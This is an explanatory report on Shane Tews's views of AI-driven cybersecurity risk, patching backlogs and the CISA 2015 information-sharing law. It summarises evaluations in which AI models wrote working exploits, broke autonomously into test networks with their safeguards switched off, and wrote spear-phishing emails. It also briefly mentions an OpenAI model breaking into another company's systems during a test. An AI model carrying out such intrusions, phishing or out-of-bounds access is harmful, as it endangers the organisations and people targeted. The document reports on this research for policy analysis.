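# Shane Tews on AI and cybersecurity: threats, defenses and policy responses

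## Who is Shane Tews, and what has she said about AI and cybersecurity?

Shane Tews writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a center-right think tank in Washington. She argues that AI has made decades of neglected software dangerous because it finds flaws far faster than people can repair them. She wants Congress to keep in force the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats with each other and with the government. She also thinks industry should lead the defense against AI-enabled attacks, with government following closely as a partner.

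Tews is a nonresident senior fellow at AEI and hosts its podcast, *Explain to Shane*. She came to cybersecurity through politics and business. According to *Shane Tews*, a biography from Constituting America, she earned a degree in public relations and political science, joined the Department of Transportation in 1989, and worked in the White House Office of Cabinet Affairs under George H. W. Bush in 1991 and 1992. She then spent three years as legislative director for Gary Franks, a Republican congressman from Connecticut. After that she worked in government relations, first at the free-market advocacy group Citizens for a Sound Economy and then at the liquor makers' trade association. In 2001 she moved to Verisign, where she ran global public policy until 2012.

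According to a 2026 interview about her career, Carlton Fields' *No Password Required*, Tews helped introduce modems to the Bush White House and explained the internet to legislators on Capitol Hill who stared back blankly. In the interview, she argued for regulating outcomes rather than inputs, which roughly means writing rules about the harm a technology does and letting companies decide how to build it. She also said that most organizations and individuals have much less protection than they think, and that nobody knows whom to call when something goes wrong.

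She still doubts lawmakers' grasp of technology. In *Navigating AI Policy*, an interview that the security company Forcepoint recorded in autumn 2025, she described visiting Sri Lanka, where the plan was to keep all the country's data in a national cloud on the island. She said that when she asked where the electricity for the servers would come from, she was told Australia. She also called herself "a free marketer capitalist." Asked about a new United Nations treaty on cybercrime, she said she would first check whether China and Russia had signed it and that her answer would be no if they had, though she acknowledged that she had not yet looked at the text.

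Verisign probably matters most for her present views. The company keeps the master directory of internet addresses ending in .com, so it has a stake in both security and who makes the rules for the internet. Private and nonprofit bodies set most of the rules for internet addresses, and governments mainly advise. Her later argument that industry should lead on AI looks much like that arrangement, though she does not draw the parallel in making it.

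Tews found a more relaxed attitude to security at AEI than at a technology company where she had worked, which treated security as its number one risk. She described the difference at a June 2026 panel for congressional staff, transcribed in Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026). After she joined the think tank, a friend in the field called to say that Chinese hackers had broken into AEI's systems and were monitoring them at that moment. On her way to the head of IT, she ran into Arthur Brooks, then AEI's president, and told him. Brooks asked whether the hackers were reading AEI's papers and seemed pleased at the idea, but she could not get him to care about the breach beyond that.

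Tews has also been president of Logan Circle Strategies, a firm that advises clients on technology and policy, since 2014. Her Constituting America biography does not name the clients, so it doesn't show whether any of them would gain from the policies she recommends. She also chairs the board of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, and sits on the board of SeedAI, a nonprofit. She told Forcepoint that Anthropic, the AI company she holds up as a model in 2026, had asked AEI early on to look at its data on AI and the workforce, and she praised the company for sharing the data. Such contact between a company and a think tank is ordinary, but it means that she knew and liked Anthropic's way of working before she wrote about its security program.

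### How a flaw becomes a break-in, and how it gets repaired

At the June panel, Tews compared neglected software to an open third-floor window that the owner has forgotten about and that someone could easily reach from the neighbor's house. The comparison can be used to explain most of the field's vocabulary.

Suppose a builder has sold the same house to thousands of families, and the catch on the third-floor window does not hold. The bad catch is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker could use to do something the owner does not allow. To get in, a burglar still has to work out how to cross from the neighbor's roof and lift the window. That method is the *exploit*, which in software is usually a piece of working code. Until the builder learns about the catch, the flaw is a *zero-day*, because the builder has had zero days to fix it. Once the builder knows, the company can design a better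 catch, check that it does not jam the window, and mail this *patch* to every family. A family that does not install the patch is as exposed as before, and burglars may by then have learned about the flaw from the notice sent with it.

The people who find software vulnerabilities may be the maker's own staff, outside researchers or criminals. They read the code or feed a program strange inputs until it misbehaves. A well-meaning finder normally tells the maker in private and keeps the details from the public until a patch is ready. Defenders therefore need time between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Venable who spoke on the June panel, said that people in the field used to expect that interval to be two weeks for some flaws and months for others.

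Much of it goes on routine work such as patching. Liz Chernow of Comcast, another panelist, explained that a security team has to test each patch to make sure that fixing one system does not break another. Schwartz described an infrastructure company that could handle only three patches at a time for this reason. Installation is the last step and the easiest to skip. Whenever Tews visits her relatives in Denver, they ask her to fix their phones, and she refuses until they have updated their software.

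### The agency, the law and the standards bodies

Two of the four official names that recur in her work are almost the same. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is the federal government's civilian cyber defense agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA 2015 is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protections, including protection from liability, when they share information about cyber threats and defenses, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The law is three years older than the agency. The shared initials have caused trouble in Congress, and Tews usually says "CISA 15" when she means the law.

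The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models. Kertai and Castro recount in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) that NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden and remade it as CAISI under President Trump.

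### Her work on the subject, and whose views it holds

Tews's articles and podcasts on cybersecurity from 2024 to November 2026, together with the panel she moderated, run as follows.

- June 3, 2024: *Inside Tech's $2 Trillion Technical Debt* (2024), a podcast with Ken Silva, a veteran technology and security executive. Technical debt is the cost that builds up when organizations keep old or hastily written software in use and do not repair or replace it.
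- October 16, 2025: *The Front Door to Your Digital Ecosystem* (2025), a podcast with the founders of the company AegisAI on email and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password.
- November 17, 2025: *Restoring America's Cyber Shield* (2025), an article urging Congress to bring back CISA 2015.
- December 18, 2025: *Will Congress Allow One of the Nation's Critical Cybersecurity Laws to Lapse?* (2025), a podcast with three specialists on the same law.
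- January 29, 2026: *Technology and Vulnerability* (2026), a podcast with Greg Oslan on why existing security measures have not stopped cybercrime.
- April 20, 2026: *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Is a Warning* (2026), an article on technical debt. Its occasion was Claude Mythos Preview ("Mythos"), an AI model that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits, and Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected companies early access to the model so that they could repair their software.
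- May 28, 2026: *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (2026), an article making the case for industry leadership.
- June 12, 2026: the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel, which she moderated ten days after President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.
- July 9, 2026: *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (2026), the transcript of a podcast on that order with Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. The legal site Lawfare had already released the conversation on June 16, as an episode of Frazier's *Scaling Laws* (2026).
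- August 6, 2026: *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (2026), a podcast with Evan Swarztrauber, a former adviser at the Federal Communications Commission, recorded after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.
- October 29, 2026: *Can We Verify Age Without Giving Up Our Privacy?* (2026), a podcast on age verification laws that also takes in cybersecurity.
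- November 2, 2026: *The PHP Cyber Incident Shows that Congress Needs to Patch Its Own Code* (2026), an article asking Congress to renew CISA 2015 by December 11.
- November 12, 2026: *Why Is It So Hard to Stay Safe Online?* (2026), a second podcast with Oslan, on scams.

AI became central to Tews's writing on cybersecurity only in April 2026. She does not mention AI in her November 2025 article, so her case for the information-sharing law came before her alarm about Mythos and does not depend on it.

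Eight of the thirteen items are podcasts in which Tews interviews guests. AEI publishes the transcripts under the line "By Shane Tews", so readers can easily mistake a guest's opinion for hers. Her own views are in the four articles, the podcast introductions, her remarks as a moderator, and interviews where she is the guest.

In the August 6 transcript, Swarztrauber says that companies had an "implicit bargain" to ship products fast and patch them later, and that later usually meant never. The remark could be mistaken for Tews's because she had used the same phrase and made the same point in her April article. Swarztrauber, not Tews, then raises the objection that a company with legal protection may have less reason to clean up its software.

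Tews's guests sometimes come close to contradicting her. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a guest on the December 2025 podcast, said that companies used to complain of having to call 17 agencies after an attack but now need to call only CISA. Tews told Carlton Fields in 2026 that nobody knows whom to call. Both could be right, since Lewis was talking about companies that report to the government and Tews had individuals in mind as well. But a reader who took the December transcript for her opinion would get her view backwards.

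Sources can also fail to credit Tews for her own ideas. The summary preceding the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's transcript attributes the argument about technical debt to the panelist Prem Trivedi of New America, another think tank, but in the transcript Trivedi credits it to an article Tews had written in April. AEI's cuts can hide her contribution too. In the July transcript, Frazier says he loves "that idea of an infinity loop" between work and education, but nothing before it explains whose idea he means. It was very likely hers, since she had used the image in her interview with Forcepoint months earlier.

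In her April 2026 article, Tews writes that she discussed technical debt as a policy concern "two years ago", and explains that organizations put up with outdated systems because finding the flaws in them cost more than the risk seemed to justify. The abridged transcript of the 2024 podcast shows her interest in the subject, but the closest argument in it comes from Silva, who says that engineers get credit for adding features and none for fixing bugs. Tews may well have said more in the full recording.

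Tews's work can also be confused with that of other AEI writers. John Bailey wrote the institute's May 8, 2026 article on Mythos and the government's response, *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (2026). He wants CAISI to have more staff, technical depth and authority, while Tews chose a different emphasis three weeks later. AEI's scholars also disagree about privacy, as Tews told the June panel that she favors a national privacy law but that one of her colleagues thinks the country can do without one.

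## How does Tews think AI changes attack and defense, and does the evidence bear her out?

Tews gave her fullest account of AI and security in her article of April 20, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. She begins by saying that for years software companies shipped products fast, kept them compatible with older ones and put off repairs. Banks, utilities and hospitals ended up running new programs on top of code written decades ago. The old code had flaws, but finding them was slow and costly, so leaving it alone was a tolerable risk.

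Tews thinks Mythos ruins that bet. It finds flaws quickly and chains them, combining several into an attack that none of them would allow alone. But remediation is slow and "remains stubbornly human". Small teams of volunteers maintain much of the code that everyone depends on, and many company systems are so brittle that changing one part may break another. As discovery speeds up, the gap between finding flaws and fixing them widens.

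She concludes from this that Washington should make modernizing software a separate priority, alongside its older concerns with information sharing, breach disclosure and liability. She also expects rival companies, foreign states and criminals to build similar models soon, so Glasswing would be only a temporary head start.

Tews names no grant, tax credit, purchasing rule or deadline that would bring about modernization, and she doesn't say who would pay for it. That is a serious gap, since by her own account organizations kept old software because replacing it was expensive. A bank that now fears large losses may pay anyway, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library has no budget. Two speakers on the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel in June were more specific. Prem Trivedi wanted Congress to fund and staff the repair of open-source software, which is code that anyone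 may use and change. Kate Charlet of Google suggested using government purchasing and support for modernization projects.

### What the models have found

Most of the evidence on discovery comes from Anthropic, which gains if its model, Mythos, looks powerful. The company launched Glasswing on April 7 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave more than 40 other organizations access. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the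 machine. The maintainers had patched all of these flaws before the announcement.

Tews's argument is about cost, and the technical report published the same day supports it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that a thousand attempts on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. Anthropic also compared Mythos with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at writing exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit by morning.

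The same examples fit her argument about technical debt less well. OpenBSD is not neglected software, and Carlini and colleagues call FFmpeg one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. The flaws in both survived years of careful maintenance, so replacing abandoned systems would not have removed them. The bank and utility systems that worry Tews most are largely private, and outsiders can't see what Mythos has found in them. Neglected code very probably has more flaws than well-kept code, but that is an inference.

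According to Anthropic's May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos rated serious. About 91% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated.

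The security specialist Bruce Schneier criticizes the program in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He calls it a "fantastic PR move", objects that Anthropic withholds the details, and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. If he is right about other models, that would undercut Anthropic's marketing but strengthen Tews's case, because attackers would not have to wait for a rival to Mythos.

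Ari Schwartz told the June panel that a company in the program had about 50 flaws needing urgent patches two years earlier and was finding 40 a day with Mythos. Schwartz called this a 300-fold change. That is about right if the 50 were a yearly figure, since 40 a day is 14,600 a year, or 292 times 50, but Schwartz did not say so explicitly. The example is also a secondhand account of one unnamed company's experience. A first scan of old code turns up flaws that had accumulated over decades, and the company can't keep finding 40 a day once it has worked through them.

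Tews's prediction that other companies would catch up has held. In April, Mythos became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks and published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the hardest network in every completed run, without human help, although the institute had not planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start.

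### Does repair lag behind?

Anthropic keeps a public count of the possible vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. As of November 2, it had listed 37,966 and reported 5,087 of them to maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). To its knowledge, the maintainers had patched 629 of those reported, or about 12%.

A lower number has circulated more widely. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports 217 vulnerabilities fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, based on *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two counts and finds that VulnCheck included only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch.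 Neither number includes flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes in its own products. By either count, fixes in open-source projects lag far behind discoveries, as Tews predicted.

The count may still make maintainers look slower than they are. Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between September 8 and November 2, so many of the reports were probably recent, and others were wrong. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Poireault reports that 19 of them described no vulnerability and that Stenberg had confirmed six as low severity. False reports can't lead to patches, but they still take hours to check. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time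 to write patches.

Repair goes much faster where a paid team owns the code. In May Anthropic said that business customers had used its Claude Security tool, running a model already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own software. Microsoft's monthly security releases have also grown, from an average of about 100 vulnerabilities before June 2026 to 1,415 in October, according to figures from Cisco's research unit Talos in Hinton (2026), *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. So "stubbornly human" is too sweeping a description of repair, because well-funded software makers can now produce patches far faster than they could a year ago.

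Customers then have to install the patches. The infrastructure company that could test only three patches at a time had asked a supplier why there were suddenly 50. Schwartz told the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel that the supplier said to expect 50 a week from every piece of software the company ran. He had also heard from companies that using AI to write fixes costs more in computing and takes more human attention than using it to find flaws. Companies were moving engineers off new features to do the work, at a time when investors expected AI to let them cut staff.

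The Department of Homeland Security responded shortly before the June panel with a binding operational directive, which federal agencies must follow. Tews said it gives them three days to fix a vulnerability. That deadline presumably applies only to the most dangerous flaws, since Schwartz said agencies are supposed to weigh a flaw's risk in context and not rely on its severity score alone. Scores can mislead because they rate flaws one at a time. Schwartz had heard that about 15% of what Mythos finds consists of chains, in which flaws with low scores add up to a critical one.

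Tews recalled a woman, from Estonia she thought, who couldn't understand why Americans took so long when her country could do it in four hours. Tews joked that you can walk across that country in four hours, but size does matter, and three days is very short for a large organization with old systems. An agency also has to wait for someone to write the patch, and Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch.

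### How many flaws do attackers use?

In April Tews wrote that AI had made technical debt "an immediately exploitable risk surface". Schwartz's account supports her, since Mythos supplies exploit code with each flaw and companies can no longer treat the danger as theoretical. But attackers don't use most exploitable flaws.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws and that this share has stayed stable. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about 670 of the flaws published in 2025 and about 1,400 of those published so far in 2026.

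Other counts put the increase lower. Talos compared a 105% rise in published vulnerabilities with a 37% rise in additions to CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Only one of the 1,415 flaws in Microsoft's October release was already under attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), however, concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, cites its finding that exploitation grew by almost 100%. Exploitation probably grew by between a third and 100%, and not all of that growth is due to AI.

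The low share suggests how defenders with too many patches could prioritize them. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises them to consider evidence of attacks, how exposed a system is and how much its failure would harm the business.

VulnCheck also uses exploitation figures to argue that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It credits Anthropic with 442 published vulnerabilities and says attackers have exploited two of them. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, published in July, Poireault (2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI was, for now, helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them. These numbers weaken any claim that Anthropic's findings have led to a wave of attacks. They are much weaker evidence against what Tews fears, because Anthropic reports flaws privately, which should keep exploitation low, while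 a criminal group with an equally good model would not report anything. Charlet told the June panel that only the month before, Google had documented its first case of an attacker using AI to find and exploit a zero-day.

Tews was therefore right about what the models can do. Her phrase overstates what attackers had done with them by November 2026.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Technology companies make a more hopeful case than Tews does. Charlet described a Google tool, CodeMender, that writes fixes for the flaws it finds, and said that developers could eventually have AI check new code as they write it, so that fewer flaws reach customers. Schwartz, who represents security companies, added that AI lets organizations rewrite all their code from an outdated programming language, which they used to say was impossible.

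Carlini and colleagues point to the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. When fuzzers first became widely used, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a standard part of defense. Anthropic's researchers expect language models to become one too and eventually help defenders more than attackers, though attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly. Talos also expects the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

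Google, Anthropic and Cisco all sell security products, which is a reason for some caution, but the argument is sound. Defenders can scan software before they release it, while attackers have to wait until afterward. This advantage depends on defenders having the tools, and access has widened since April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organizations in June. In August, Anthropic began scanning business customers' code with the newer Mythos 5, giving them the results but not the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, on top of the $4 million it donated in April.

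Even the optimists on the panel expected a difficult period first. Charlet thought it would last 12 to 18 months. Schwartz called the short term "unfathomably bad", but thought that random unpatched flaws might one day disappear almost entirely.

Tews sounds as worried as Schwartz about the short term and makes no forecast for the long term. At the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel, she pointed out that a defender has to watch everything, while a criminal needs only one way in. She compared the arrival of Mythos to a hotel where every door has just opened. In April she had asked whether institutions would modernize before everyone had the capability, but she didn't predict the outcome.

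The biggest weakness in Tews's April argument is that she never considers using AI to write the patches. That possibility weakens her premise that repair will stay slow, but it strengthens her proposal to modernize old systems. If AI can rewrite a bank's forgotten code at a price the bank will pay, modernization is a much more realistic policy than it was when organizations first put it off.

### Phishing and fraud

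Modern software would not stop an attacker who logs in with someone else's password. Schwartz said companies still named identity, meaning control over who can log in as whom, as their number one weakness. Tews does not mention phishing or deepfakes (faked recordings or images of real people) in her April article.

Tews discussed phishing mainly in an October 2025 episode of Explain to Shane, when she interviewed Cy Khormaee and Ryan Luo, former Google employees who founded AegisAI. According to the episode notes, phishing had caused a data breach at 68% of IT teams' organizations in the past year, and nearly 66% of IT leaders admitted to clicking a malicious link. AegisAI sells email security, so its founders benefit when listeners find such numbers alarming.

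A controlled experiment gives a better idea of what AI adds. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 participants into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. Generic messages got 12% of recipients to click the link, while messages that human experts had tailored to each recipient got 54%. AI agents that researched the recipients online and wrote to them without human help also got 54%. The agents were built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 models that are far less capable than current ones. When a person helped the AI, the rate was 56%, but with about 25 people in each group, that difference is too small to be meaningful. The AI was no more persuasive than the experts, but a criminal can use it against thousands of people for very little money.

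Tews said at the June panel that thieves steal data because they want money, and "a lot of times the data is the money". She recommends two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone, because "you're just that much harder to get into than the guy who didn't." Schwartz told the same audience that fraud and scams had become the leading cybersecurity problem internationally, overtaking ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment.

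AI can help here too. At one bank in the Glasswing program, a criminal took over a customer's email account, made spoof phone calls and tried to transfer $1.5 million. According to Anthropic, Mythos helped the bank spot and stop the transfer.

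## Why does Tews want the information-sharing law kept in force?

Tews wants Congress to keep CISA 2015 because it settles in advance most of the worries that can discourage companies from sharing warnings about attacks. A bank that spots an attack can warn other banks before the same criminals reach them, but its lawyers may hesitate because the warning might contain customers' data, look like collusion with a competitor or reach a regulator. Tews made her fullest case for the law in November 2025 and was still asking for a renewal a year later.

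### What the law protects

The U.S. Code (2017) defines a "cyber threat indicator" as information needed to describe or identify a threat. Examples include strange traffic that suggests someone is probing a network, a method of getting past a security control, and a trick that gets an employee to let an attacker in. A vulnerability counts too, whether a person or an AI model found it. The law also covers defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks a malicious address, but not measures that damage other people's computers.

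The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows a company to monitor its own network, and anyone else's with written consent. The company may share threat indicators with other companies and with federal, state and local governments. Before sharing, it must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

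Tews stresses four protections:

- **Lawsuits.** Nobody can successfully sue a company for monitoring or sharing that follows the law's rules.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange threat information and help each other respond to an attack.
- **Public records.** The government must withhold what companies share from anyone who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act.
- **Regulators.** Agencies may not use the shared information to take action against a company's lawful activities, though they may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules.

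Tews gives the example of a bank that detects unusual traffic, possibly the start of a wider attack on the financial sector. Suppose the bank is JPMorgan Chase and it wants to warn Bank of America. With the law in force, its security team removes the customer details it knows are irrelevant and sends the attacker's address and method the same afternoon. If a customer record slips through and the customer sues over the sharing, the court must promptly dismiss the case. The bank normally has to use a reporting system at the Department of Homeland Security to get the same protection when it tells the federal government.

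Without the law, the bank could still send the warning. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the law's expiration does not necessarily prevent sharing, and that earlier exchanges stay protected. But the general counsel, rather than the security team, would decide whether to share. Ari Schwartz of Venable estimates in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* that the legal reviews can take months or years, if a company decides to share at all. A warning delayed that long would come too late to help against an attack in progress.

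Tews goes too far when she writes that attackers know companies "cannot legally coordinate their defenses" without the law. Companies could still coordinate, but more slowly and at more risk. A bank would probably win an antitrust case over a warning about hackers, since such a warning has nothing to do with fixing prices, but most general counsel would rather avoid the lawsuit.

### Two lapses and another deadline

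The law had a ten-year term and expired on September 30, 2025, the day before a government shutdown began. On November 12, Congress extended it through January 30, 2026, without other changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a spending law on February 3 that extended it through September 30, 2026. That renewal was retroactive to the original expiration, according to the legal note *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that kept sharing information during the gaps should therefore have been covered, but they could not have counted on it at the time.

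The law did not lapse a third time in September. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a short-term funding package moved the deadline to December 11. In early December 2026 the law was still in force but due to expire within days.

The best chance of a longer renewal is the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House provision. They argued that AI had shortened the time between discovering a weakness and using it in an attack, so defenders needed to share information faster.

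### The 80 percent that nobody measured

Tews published *Restoring America's Cyber Shield* on November 17, 2025, five days after the extension, but the article describes the law as expired and urges Congress to bring it back. She may have written it during the shutdown. However, she repeated the mistake on December 18, when she introduced a podcast on the law by calling it "no longer active". One of her guests, the lawyer Cristin Flynn Goodwin, said in the same episode that the protections for sharing with the government were still in place "for now".

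She also writes that the law's expiration "has led to an estimated 80 percent decrease" in the sharing of threat intelligence. She names no source, but the number was circulating before the law expired. CyberScoop's *Here's what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month*, from August 2025, quotes Emily Park, a Democratic staffer on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, as expecting "maybe an 80 to 90% reduction" in the raw flow of information. CyberScoop put that at the high end of the warnings and noted that some of the organizations issuing them benefit from the law. A week into the lapse, the law firm Goodwin's alert *CISA 2015 Lapses With Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025) attributed an 80% estimate to "some analysts and political staffers". Tews very probably took the figure from these estimates, which were forecasts, and reported it as something that had happened.

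The actual effects seem to have been milder. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, so he had reason to report a collapse if he had seen one. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share and existing ones from sharing more.

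That is one person's impression, and the lapses were short. Many companies also had agreements that predate the law, which eSecurity Planet's *CISA 2015 Lapse Leaves US Cybersecurity Exposed* gave as a reason to expect little disruption at first. A permanent lapse could do much more damage as old agreements expire and lawyers become more cautious. There is therefore still a case for renewal without Tews's number, but it rests on gradual harm, whereas her article describes a sudden breakdown.

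### Rand Paul's condition

Tews blames the deadlock on "confusion" between the law and the agency with the same initials. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Paul accuses the agency of pushing social media companies to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election during Biden's presidency. The agency's leaders at the time denied this.

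Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long-term renewal if Congress adopted his amendment, which would "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech". His examples were the FBI going to Twitter's headquarters and threatening Facebook. Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the law with the agency. But Paul's examples don't concern the agency, and they suggest that he is using a bill others badly want to win a separate demand. Tews also objects to using the law as leverage over unrelated matters, and that complaint fits the facts better than Peters's.

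Tews could make a stronger argument from the text of the law. CISA 2015 defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "not protected by the First Amendment", and it excludes actions that only violate a website's terms of service. An ordinary post about vaccines or an election therefore can't be a threat under the law.

Tews still overstates the point when she calls the law and the agency's conduct "entirely separate issues". The law required Homeland Security to set up a way of receiving threat information, and the agency, which Congress created in 2018, now handles much of that work, as GovCIO Media's *Shutdown Turns Focus to Cyber Information-Sharing Law* explains. A senator who distrusts the agency has some reason to examine the law under which it receives information. Paul says his amendment would leave the sharing rules unchanged, so accepting some version of it might resolve the dispute.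 Tews does not consider this option in her article.

Others share her complaint about the name, and it may have had some effect. One of Peters's bills would rename the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. A bill that the House Homeland Security Committee approved unanimously would call it the Widespread Information Management for the Welfare of Infrastructure and Government Act.

The November elections may matter more. Democrats won the Senate, so Paul will lose the chair in January. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, cosponsored his bill to extend the law for ten years without changes. But Paul will still be able to object to a quick vote, and the December deadline comes before he loses the chair.

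### Privacy

Civil liberties groups and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon opposed the law in 2015 as a surveillance measure. Tews does not answer them in her November article, where she writes that the law "concentrates solely on technical threat data". Most of what companies share is technical threat data, but the law's text allows them to share other information too.

A company has to remove only the personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat, so JPMorgan could legally share a log containing a customer's email address if it didn't know the address was there. Under the U.S. Code, information that reaches Homeland Security goes automatically to other federal bodies, including the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The government may then use it for purposes beyond cybersecurity, including preventing serious economic harm and prosecuting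 identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

Agencies must follow privacy guidelines, which include destroying personal information once they know it isn't directly related to a permitted use. Whether that is enough depends on how much one trusts the agencies. But the objection is mainly to what the government does with the data. Congress could shorten the list of permitted uses without weakening the protection for a bank that warns another bank, and Tews's case depends mostly on that protection.

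### Does the law reward companies that sold insecure products?

In August 2026, Evan Swarztrauber put a different objection to Tews on behalf of what he called "a consumer or skeptic". The objection was that companies spent years selling products without enough security because they wanted market share, and that they have little reason to change if the law protects them when they own up. He summed this up as "As long as I go to confession, I can keep sinning". He added that some people think the threat of lawsuits would make companies clean up their software.

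The U.S. Code's section *Protection from liability* (2024) rules out lawsuits over monitoring a system and over sharing or receiving an indicator. The objection wrongly assumes that the law also protects a company from lawsuits over the flaw itself. Swarztrauber's own example was a smart speaker with no security. If its maker reports the flaw to the government, nobody can sue the maker for reporting it, but a customer attacked through the speaker can still sue over the speaker under whatever product or consumer law applies.

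The skeptic has a better point about the protections from records requests and regulators. The customer's lawyer can't get the maker's report from the government, and a regulator may not use it against lawful conduct. Both could still learn about the flaw in other ways, such as from internal records that a court orders the maker to produce. So the law makes a negligent company somewhat harder to investigate, but it does not excuse the negligence.

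Under the same section, the law also creates no duty to share information, or to warn others or act after receiving a warning. A company that learns of a flaw in its product through CISA 2015 therefore isn't required by that law to fix it. Lawmakers who want software makers to pay for insecure products would need to pass a separate law, and renewing CISA 2015 wouldn't prevent that.

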